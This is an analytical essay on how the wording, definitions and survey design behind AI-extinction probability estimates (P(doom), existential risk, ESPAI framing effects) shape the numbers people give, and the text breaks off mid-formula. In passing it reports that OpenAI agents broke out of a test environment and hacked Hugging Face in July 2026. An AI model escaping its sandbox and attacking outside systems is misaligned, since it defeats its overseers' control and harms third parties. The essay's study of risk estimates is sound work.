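# How the wording and reading of AI risk questions shape probability estimates

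## What does a stated probability of AI catastrophe measure?

For about a decade, survey teams, forecasting projects and journalists have asked people how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. Most answer with a percentage. People in the field informally call this figure a P(doom), meaning one person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. They usually quote it without a definition, a date or a condition. Published figures range from just above zero to over 95%, partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they are answering different questions.

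### Three estimates from September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post on X that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Employees of several AI companies backed the warning, and some gave their own probability estimates. In a footnote to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who thinks the fears are exaggerated, lists three estimates from those weeks (above 10%, about 50%, and 70%) and adds that they rest on different assumptions. The assumptions differ so much that we can't rank the three people by pessimism from the numbers alone.

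The lowest figure comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment science, or how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces in full, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put it at ">10% within the next decade". This is an unconditional estimate of the probability that AI kills every human by around September 2036. It gives only a lower bound, so his private estimate could be 11% or 60%.

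Retellings changed the claim within days. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the "more than" and the decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than" and added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not stated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030, about six years too early. She may have confused the post with Coxon's, which referred to "the end of the decade".

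In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The same sentence mentions two to ten years, but that is the period of the human actions he expects to decide the outcome. He doesn't say when the deaths would happen. He also says he claims no precision. He had explained why in an earlier statement, reported in Russian by Glavred in *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, which draws on the British Express. He recalled that some years before, he had settled on a range of 10% to 90% and did not trust himself to be more exact. He later decided it was more honest to give the middle of the range.

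Marcus Williams works on safety oversight at OpenAI. Most readers learned of his 70% estimate through press reports, which differ on a detail. El Balad's *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات* reports that he wrote that human extinction within a few years looked very likely unless governments regulated AI or the laboratories agreed to slow down together, and that he gave the figure of 70% over three years in a reply to that post. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* reports that he gave the number because someone asked for a percentage, and repeats the condition alongside it. Both report that he thought regulation or a slowdown quite possible.

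That last remark means the 70% applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown. Williams's overall probability also depends on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is, and how much risk he thinks would remain in that case. As a hypothetical example, if he gave regulation or a slowdown an even chance and put the remaining risk at 10%, his overall probability would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. If he thought regulation or a slowdown 80% likely, with the same remaining risk, it would be 22%. Hubinger's figure covers a decade, so it also needs adjusting before it can be compared with a three-year forecast. If he had said exactly 10% and spread the risk evenly over the decade, about 3% would fall in the first three years, though he may well not spread it evenly.

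Other estimates have the same problem. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction "at least a 10% chance" in a video covered by The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. The report gives no deadline, so his figure is not directly comparable to Hubinger's similar one, because a person's probability of extinction at any time must be at least as high as their probability of extinction within ten years. Shendruk defines P(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. But *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) attributes to Amodei a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

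Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI foundation's board in September 2026, tends to give more than one number, and listeners tend to merge them. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he put the chance of "doom" shortly after human-level AI at up to 50-50, and the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%. In November 2026, he said an AI takeover was something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast as they could. He also gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year people would be dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes both November estimates but opens with a coin toss over "the next year or so", combining the probability from the first with the deadline from the second.

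### What kind of number this is

All of these are subjective probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly a person believes something will happen. A bet is a common way to make such a number precise. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is 0.1 should regard 10 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so in that case the bet is only a thought experiment, but the same arithmetic applies. The probability that one of several mutually exclusive outcomes will happen is the sum of their probabilities, and a broad outcome can never be less likely than a narrow one inside it. We can use these rules to check whether a person's answers contradict each other, but not whether a consistent set of answers is any good.

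Critics object to putting any number on the risk. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that most people who hear "10%" from an alignment lead take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk calls the figure a hunch with a percent sign and contrasts it with weather forecasts and the odds of dying in a plane crash, which draw on physics and long records. The critics are right that estimates of AI risk lack this kind of evidence. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

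A subjective probability reports a person's belief, not a frequency, and people making decisions act on such beliefs whether or not they write them down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who says he does not know how worried to be, gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That figure is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since a thousandth of the world's population is a little over eight million people. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number would be a tenth as large.

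A single figure also doesn't show how firmly the person holds it. Irving's 50% is the middle of a very wide range, while another person might reach 50% from a detailed model and defend it to within five points. Taking the middle is reasonable for a one-off event, because someone evenly unsure between 10% and 90% ought to bet as if the chance were 50%. It is harder with a lopsided range, where "the middle" may mean either of two numbers. Between 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary midpoint is about 5%, but the multiplicative midpoint is 1%, which is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top.

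Whether such numbers deserve trust depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 200 days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about 20 of them. A single forecast of one event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and nobody would be left to score forecasts after human extinction, so evidence about a forecaster's accuracy has to come from other questions.

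### Who gets asked

Elicitation means getting a person to state a belief as a number or a range by a set procedure. The September posts followed no such procedure, so each writer chose the outcome, the deadline and whether to give a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI replied to Hubinger that he did not know his probabilities "on literal extinction", and tables of P(doom) values rarely include answers like that. A survey fixes the question in advance and picks whom to ask, which removes some of these problems.

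Most of the answers come from four groups. AI researchers build or study the systems, but few have any training in forecasting. AI safety specialists work to prevent AI catastrophe, so their field probably attracts people who already find it plausible. Superforecasters were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on events much nearer than 2100. Most members of the public have no experience in either AI or forecasting, and they learn about AI largely from news and fiction.

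Three survey programmes come up often. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the US public repeatedly since 2025.

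### From question to answer in four steps

Even when a question's wording is fixed, the answer depends on how the respondent arrives at it. In the 1980s the psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided that process into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, and fitting the judgement to the available answers. He was describing ordinary surveys, which might ask how often someone saw a doctor last year, and each step is harder when the question is about an event nobody has ever seen.

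A survey might ask, "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" A respondent has to decide whether AI "causes" an extinction if a terrorist uses it to design a virus, and whether it still counts as extinction if a few thousand people survive. Most people decide such points without noticing, and they decide them differently. A follow-up question sometimes clarifies what a respondent meant. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told a television audience there was a 70% chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad", and when asked to clarify he said "extinction", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*. He narrowed the outcome without changing the 70%. A questionnaire with space only for a number would have recorded the 70% but not the ambiguity about what it referred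 to.

Recall also goes wrong, because someone asked about extinction, unlike someone asked about doctor's visits, has no cases to remember. They draw instead on whatever comes to mind most easily, such as a film, an argument, a colleague's opinion or last week's news. The Standard reports that public alarm rose after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so the same person polled in June and again in August could easily have drawn on different material. That material includes other people's estimates. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, which matches the figure and time span in Hubinger's post of the same week. A respondent who remembers a well-known figure and adjusts it slightly has not given an independent estimate.

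The respondent must then make the judgement, for which there is no agreed method. One hypothetical respondent might multiply an 80% chance that someone builds AI far beyond human ability by 2100, a 10% chance that humanity then permanently loses control of it, and a 25% chance that everyone dies if so, to get 2%. Raising the second number to 20% doubles the answer to 4%, though few people could say with confidence whether they believe 10% or 20%. Another respondent might start from the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity and give an answer close to zero. A third could take the middle of a wide range, as Irving did.

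Finally, the respondent has to turn the judgement into an answer. Williams's "very likely" became 70% when someone wanted a percentage, but another person could have meant 90% by the same words. If the form accepts only whole percentages, a respondent who thinks the chance is one in 5,000 must enter 0 or 1, and 1% is fifty times too high. People also adjust their answers for their audience. Coxon alleged that executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" and voice more fear in private. Shendruk suspects the reverse, that talk of extinction serves the companies' interests. Neither offers a private figure to compare with a public one, so the size and direction of the adjustment are unknown.

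### One set of beliefs, three answers

The first step alone can greatly distort the answer. The invented respondent who multiplied might assign the following probabilities to outcomes by 2100. Extinction from AI gets 2%, permanent disempowerment (humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future) gets 6%, and any other lasting loss of most of the future's value, such as a worldwide dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent, gets 12%. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to 20%, and the remaining 80% covers every future without such a loss. Someone then asks this respondent for the probability of an "AI catastrophe", a term that sources define differently.

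| What the respondent takes "AI catastrophe" to cover | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 2% | 2% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2% + 6% | 8% |
| Any lasting loss of most of the future's value | 2% + 6% + 12% | 20% |

The highest answer is ten times the lowest, even though the respondent's beliefs are the same in each case. If 100 people held exactly these beliefs, and half read the question in the narrowest way and half in the broadest, a survey would record 50 answers of 2% and 50 of 20%. An analyst could mistake this for a disagreement between optimists and pessimists. The mean would be 11%, which is not the answer on any of the three readings.

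People can also give the same answer while holding different beliefs. Suppose a second hypothetical person gives 8% to extinction and 0% to the other two outcomes, and so answers 8% on every reading. If the first person uses the middle reading, both answer 8%, although the second thinks extinction is four times as likely as the first does. Asking about the three outcomes separately would show the difference, because the first would answer 2%, 6% and 12%, and the second 8%, 0% and 0%.

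## Which outcomes do people count as catastrophe, doom or existential risk?

People use all three readings in that example, often under the same name. In its report on the September posts, Axios wrote that researchers calculate "the risk of human extinction", and in the next sentence gave odds of 10%, 20% and higher for "the possibility of AI catastrophe". Gowers uses "x-risk", short for "existential risk", to mean the chance that AI kills everyone, but the philosophers who made "existential risk" popular meant something much wider.

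### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Most writers on the subject take their definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who refined it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defines it there as a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...".

Some definitions of existential risk include outcomes that people survive. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) calls a risk "terminal" if it would leave its targets either annihilated or "irreversibly crippled". His examples for a single person include a permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that most readers would take a "terminal" risk to humanity to mean the end of the species, whereas Bostrom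 also includes events that people survive. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He calls extinction the most obvious way this could happen, but not the only one.

Neither definition gives a number. "Drastic" could mean losing a tenth of humanity's potential or 99% of it. Ord left his threshold vague on purpose, adding only that in an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Those two conditions differ, since a future that kept 40% of its potential would meet the first but not the second. Bostrom elsewhere describes one type of existential catastrophe as a future with only "a small fraction" of the value it could have had, which suggests he meant something close to Ord's view.

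Both philosophers also measure the loss against what humanity could have achieved, not against the present. Suppose AI systems took over the roughly 4 billion galaxies that a spacefaring civilisation could reach, but left people to live comfortably in the solar system for ever. Life might be far better than it is today, but humanity would have lost nearly everything it could have had. Bostrom's definition may not cover this case, because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which arguably includes AI systems built on Earth. If those systems did something worthwhile with the galaxies, perhaps little potential would be lost. On that reading, even human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe.

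### How much of the future has to be lost?

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He called the survey "Existential risk from AI" but kept that term out of the questions because he worried that people would confuse it with extinction. Both questions asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Among the 44 people who replied, the median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

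Several respondents explained how much their answers depended on their reading of the questions. One couldn't tell whether "drastically less" meant a wonderful future that might have been even better or a ruined world, and gave a compromise answer of 20% to both questions. Another answered 50% to the second question but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading. A third answered 56% but would have said 38% on a literal reading, since the people deploying an AI might themselves want something bad for the future. A fourth answered 96% but would have said 85% if disasters caused by developers who didn't care did not count as "unintended". Each of these shifts occurred within one person's answers, so differences in belief between people can't explain them.

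A second survey of AI risk researchers, with 75 respondents, used the term "existential catastrophe" and quoted Bostrom's definition. Its question covered more causes than Bensinger's second question, including deliberate misuse, so we would expect higher answers, but the median was 10%, a third of Bensinger's. One of the organisers suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as extinction despite the definition, and that Bensinger's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely. We can't tell how much of the gap came from the wording, because the samples also differed. MIRI staff, who averaged 80% on Bensinger's second question, made up about 19% of his respondents who gave an affiliation and only 2% in the other survey.

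When Bensinger published his results, readers disagreed about what "drastically" should mean. He thought that losing 10% of the reachable galaxies would clearly be an existential catastrophe, but that losing one galaxy, or 0.1% of the future's value, would not. One reader replied that some people who care a great deal about the long-term future would regard keeping 90% of it as a win. Another quoted Ord's phrase "very little remains". Bensinger looked again at Bostrom's categories and accepted that his own threshold was unusual, but he still found it more useful. He said he more often needed to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than a 90% loss from a 40% one.

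Bostrom's own arithmetic is consistent with a threshold of either 10% or 90%. In another paper, he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. At that rate, a 100-year delay would lose about one ten-millionth of the future's value (1% × 100 ÷ 10,000,000). He treated delays of years or decades as a much smaller concern than existential risk, so the threshold presumably lies above one ten-millionth.

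Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he thought many AI disasters would destroy so much of the future's value that the exact threshold wouldn't matter. But it does matter for people who expect medium-sized losses, and it can change who looks more pessimistic. Suppose one person sees a 20% chance of losing 99% of the future's value and no chance of a smaller loss, while another sees a 5% chance of losing 99% and a 30% chance of losing 20%. If a loss of 10% counts, the first person answers 20% and the second 35%. If the loss has to reach 90%, the first still answers 20%, but the second answers 5%. One reader suggested asking instead for the expected share of value lost, which needs no threshold and would be about 20% for the first person and 11% for the second.

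### "Doom" and "x-risk"

"Doom" is even vaguer. In an informal online poll, 21 people interested in existential risk picked the mildest scenario they would call doom. The 11 options ranged from mass suffering and extinction, through AI keeping about a thousand people alive in a space station, to a world where everyone's welfare rises dramatically but inequality grows. In scenarios near the middle, AI takes control, either after killing 10% of humanity or without bloodshed. About 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment alone as doom. A small volunteer sample can't establish what most people mean by the word, but the answers show that even people who follow the subject disagree.

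Some people's P(doom) depends heavily on whether doom includes disempowerment without mass deaths. One participant estimated that if someone builds AI with general human-level ability, there is a 15% chance of mass deaths and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass deaths. This person's P(doom) is therefore 15% if doom requires mass deaths and 75% if it includes disempowerment.

Another participant thought the middle scenarios hardly worth considering, because powerless people who are in the way end up dead. Anyone who believes this will give nearly the same probability of doom whether or not the definition includes disempowerment. Others replied that AI might spare humanity because doing so would take very few resources, or because training on human material might leave it with a little human kindness, a view they attributed to Paul Christiano. The definition therefore matters most to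 people who think humanity could lose control and survive, and a clearer definition would not settle whether it could.

People also treat a low estimate of doom as a low estimate of x-risk, sometimes without noticing. Ben Mann, of Anthropic, said in an interview that his probability of x-risk was between 0 and 10%. Many people would agree with him if he meant extinction, but he was making a much bolder claim if he meant x-risk in Bostrom's sense, because that implies at least a 90% chance that AI doesn't destroy most of humanity's potential. Someone who expects AI systems to take nearly all the resources in reach but leave people alive and comfortable could consistently put doom at 20% and existential catastrophe at over 90%. A listener who hears only the 20% may wrongly conclude that this person is optimistic about humanity's long-term future.

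The swap can also make someone sound more worried about extinction than they are. A person might give a very high P(doom) that includes fairly mild disempowerment while putting extinction at only 50%. Stating a separate probability for permanent disempowerment would prevent both misunderstandings.

Some critics think Bostrom was wrong to choose the word "existential", because people who call a war existential for a country mean that it could destroy the country, not limit its growth. His defenders answer that we need a term that covers every outcome in which humanity permanently falls far short of what it could achieve. "Doom" is sometimes the broader term. Someone who uses it for any disaster that kills 10% of humanity, and who expects the survivors to recover, could have a P(doom) higher than their probability of existential catastrophe.

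### Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

The ESPAI surveys by AI Impacts ask researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in the *FAQ* that she wanted to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. A question about extinction alone would exclude a future in which a few thousand survivors live in permanent captivity.

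The drawback is that one number now covers two outcomes. The medians of 5% or 10% in the 2023 survey are only upper limits for extinction. A researcher who answered 5% might put extinction at 4.9% or at 0.1%. Grace says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but that there is some evidence the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially if the two outcomes make people think of different causes. For example, "extinction" might suggest an engineered virus, while "disempowerment" might suggest governments and companies gradually handing decisions to machines.

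The word "similarly" is also ambiguous. One respondent might include only disempowerment that is as bad as extinction, such as the captivity example. Another might include any permanent loss of control, even in a comfortable world that AI systems run well. The second respondent could reasonably give a much higher probability.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a different objection. He was among the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023, and declined after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such wording promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Grace points out that half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That is a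 fair reply to the charge that the survey concentrates on extinction, but AI Impacts still asked people to estimate the probability of an outcome they may never have taken seriously, and separating extinction from disempowerment would not change that.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses a similar phrase. It defines p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes", which is broader than the outcome in the book's title.

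### Catastrophes far short of extinction

"Catastrophic" can mean something much milder than human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert rated whichever of 24 risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

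Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of reaching the top level within five years. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities the highest chance, 21.5%, and false or misleading information 12.8%. Even assuming cost-effective safeguards, they gave environmental harm a 12% chance and every risk at least 5%.

Evan Hubinger's estimate in September was also "more than 10%", but he meant the death of every human being. Saeri and colleagues used much lower thresholds of a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) and $100 billion (roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output). They note that the XPT's threshold was 800 million deaths, 800 times theirs. They say this makes their results hard to compare with those of forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%.

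The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but pilot testing showed that some of the risks might already be causing more damage than that every year. Respondents might therefore have been estimating the chance of something that had already happened. Before the main survey, the team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below, "severe", at $100 million to $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to neither level.

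Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that different routes to "catastrophic" may not be equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Two experts with the same expectations could therefore give different probabilities if one thought mainly about money and the other about deaths. They describe 10% as a reference point and warn that small changes to the definitions could push individual risks above or below it. Adding the 18 probabilities would not give an overall risk, because one event could count under several headings and the risks are probably correlated.

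### The Svenska Dagbladet survey

In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a survey of about 50 Nordic researchers and experts that specified both the outcome and a date. The reporter, Henning Eklund, asked for the probability that, before 2050, advanced AI would cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The answers still ranged from zero to about 80%. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the three highest, between 60% and 80%, came from mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give an estimate.

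Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University gave the zero because, he said, nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately get around safeguards, hide their intentions or act in ways humans can't control. Olle Häggström, one of the three mathematicians, quotes this on his blog and disagrees. In *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra att…* (2026), he argues that the attack on Hugging Face in July had already demonstrated such abilities. He adds that a lack of proof wouldn't justify a probability of zero anyway, just as a football team that hasn't shown it can beat a strong opponent still has some chance of winning. This second argument holds whatever the attack demonstrated. Papapetrou may have meant that he saw no reason to worry, rather than that he was certain nothing would happen.

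Eklund asked the three mathematicians why their answers were so high. Häggström suggested that the other answers were too low. AI research lost much of its funding in 1974–1980 and again in 1987–1993, after researchers had promised too much. He thinks computer science departments have discouraged speculation about future AI ever since, but admits that his evidence is anecdotal. His colleague Johan Wästlund attributed the high answers to a mathematical way of thinking, but said he couldn't rule out that the three had influenced one another.

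Everyone had the same definition and deadline, so wording is less likely to explain the spread in their estimates than the spread among the September posts. But Eklund's definition, like AI Impacts' phrase, combines extinction with another outcome, and respondents give a single number for the two together.

### Definitions in use

The table lists these definitions by how much of humanity's long-term future an outcome must destroy to count, from least to most. The order is approximate where a definition gives no number. Ranking the definitions by number of deaths would give a different order, as the last column shows. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* reports one of the thresholds, which the Forecasting Research Institute used in a 2026 survey.

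| Term and source | Mildest outcome that counts | Could everyone alive survive it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic", Saeri and colleagues | More than $100 billion in losses, more than 1 million deaths, or comparable intangible harm | Yes |
| AI-caused catastrophe, Forecasting Research Institute, as reported by Insider.gr | Death of at least 10% of the world's population | No |
| Existential catastrophe, on Bensinger's reading | Permanent loss of about 10% of the future's value | Yes |
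| Existential catastrophe, Bostrom | Permanent and "drastic" loss of potential, with no figure given | Yes |
| Existential catastrophe, Ord's *The Precipice* | Loss of the greater part of humanity's potential, with very little left | Yes |
| P(doom), Svenska Dagbladet, as quoted by Häggström | Loss of human control comparable to extinction in permanence and seriousness | Possibly |
| ESPAI question, AI Impacts | Disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction | Possibly |
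| P(doom), If Anyone Builds It | An outcome as disastrous as extinction | Unclear |
| X-risk, Gowers | Death of every human | No |

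## How much does the wording of an extinction question change researchers' answers?

Since 2022, AI Impacts has used the same phrase about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in its surveys but varied the rest of the question. Comparing the versions shows how much those variations change researchers' answers.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the largest round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and offered each person $50 to take part. They got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question at random. About half got a general wording, which asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment. A quarter got a loss-of-control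 wording, which replaced those words with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing". The other quarter got the general wording with "within the next 100 years" added. The 2022 survey had no 100-year version.

| Wording | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median | Respondents in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% | 149; 1,321 |
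| Loss of control | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% | 162; 661 |
| Within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 14.4% | 5% | none; 655 |

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in a question's wording rather than its meaning. Not every gap in the table is a framing effect, because the three versions cover different outcomes. The 100-year version excludes later extinctions, such as one in the year 2200, so its answers should be slightly lower than the general version's, and its mean was 1.8 points lower. The loss-of-control version excludes cases where someone, such as a dictator or a terrorist, uses an obedient AI to kill everyone. Its answers should also be lower than the general version's, but its mean was 3.2 points higher and its median was double.

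AI Impacts regards the answers as consistent, since every median was 5% or 10%. That is fair if the claim is only that a typical respondent puts the risk at 5% or more. Quoting a mean requires more care, because the highest mean is about a third above the lowest.

Some changes of wording barely affect the answers. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave a random group a definition with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were practically identical. However, the survey's forecasts of when machines will match people shift by decades depending on the wording.

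### The round from December 2024

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, answers to the general wording had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The median had doubled since 2023, and the mean had risen by about two points.

Portfolio also gives results for the three wordings combined. The mean answer among 1,489 respondents was 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter answered 1% or less.

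A combined mean can hide differences between wordings. Weighting the 2023 means by the number of respondents gives a combined mean of 16.6%, close to the general wording's 16.2%, because the high answers about loss of control and the low answers about the next 100 years nearly cancelled out. The later means of 18.3% for one wording and 18.2% for all three therefore don't show whether wording still mattered.

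### Why would a narrower question get a higher answer?

Extinction caused by losing control of an AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in general. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the group asked about loss of control gave a higher estimate than the group asked about AI in general. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers.

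The gaps between groups may be due to chance. Random assignment makes large groups similar on average, but one group can still end up with more worried researchers. Based on the means, the spread of answers and the group sizes, chance alone would produce a gap like the 4.8-point one in 2022 about 8% of the time, so that result on its own was weak evidence that wording mattered. The 2023 survey had many more respondents, and chance alone would produce a gap like its 3.2-point one less than 1% of the time. Both gaps also went in the same direction, which makes chance a poor explanation.

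The doubling of the median is less impressive than it looks, because people like round numbers and their answers to such questions cluster at 5% and 10%, with few in between. In 2023, 51.4% of the people who got the loss-of-control wording answered 10% or more. If that share had been two percentage points lower, with those people answering 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, probably to 5%. A small shift in opinion can therefore double a median or leave it unchanged. This also accounts for much of the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024. It doesn't explain the gap between the means, which don't jump in this way.

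Naming a vivid cause of extinction might raise researchers' estimates. A question about "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of a way everyone could die, and some will think mostly of better chatbots. "Human inability to control" AI suggests how it could happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 how strong this effect can be. They described a politically active woman named Linda, and about 85% of the people they asked thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, even though the added detail makes the description less probable.

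I would expect the same of loss of control, but ESPAI can't confirm it.

AI Impacts never asked a group about another specific cause, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus, so nobody knows whether naming any cause would raise researchers' estimates or only naming this one would.

Respondents may also have misread the question. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" can sound as if the inability were already settled. Someone who reads it that way gives the probability of extinction *if* people can't control AI, which may be far higher than the probability of both happening. If one respondent in 16 answered 50 points higher for this reason, the mean would rise by 3.1 points, almost the whole gap.

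Respondents can make the opposite mistake with the general wording. Someone who blames careless developers for a disaster might not say that "AI advances" caused it, and so might leave out the cases that the other version describes. For that person, the general question would not be the broader of the two.

### One outcome or five

Nearly everyone who took the survey also answered an older question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts' term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median probability given to the worst outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%.

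That mean is surprisingly low. "Extremely bad" seems to cover everything in the extinction questions as well as other outcomes, such as a lasting worldwide tyranny. The instruction to assume HLMI also excludes futures in which nobody ever builds it, which are probably safer. Both differences should push the mean above the 16.2% for the general extinction wording, but it was little more than half that. Differences between respondents can't explain this, because largely the same people answered both questions.

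A commenter on the blog post *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* suggested that some researchers may think severe disempowerment would be good, which could reconcile the answers. Such a researcher could give disempowerment a high probability in the extinction question and still put very little on "extremely bad". Some people do hold this view, but it would have to be common among AI researchers to explain a gap of seven points.

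### Support theory

Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why a probability can depend on how someone describes an event. They argued that people judge descriptions and not the events themselves. Each description brings a certain amount of evidence to mind, which they called its support. The judged probability that hypothesis A is true rather than its alternative B is then

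P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

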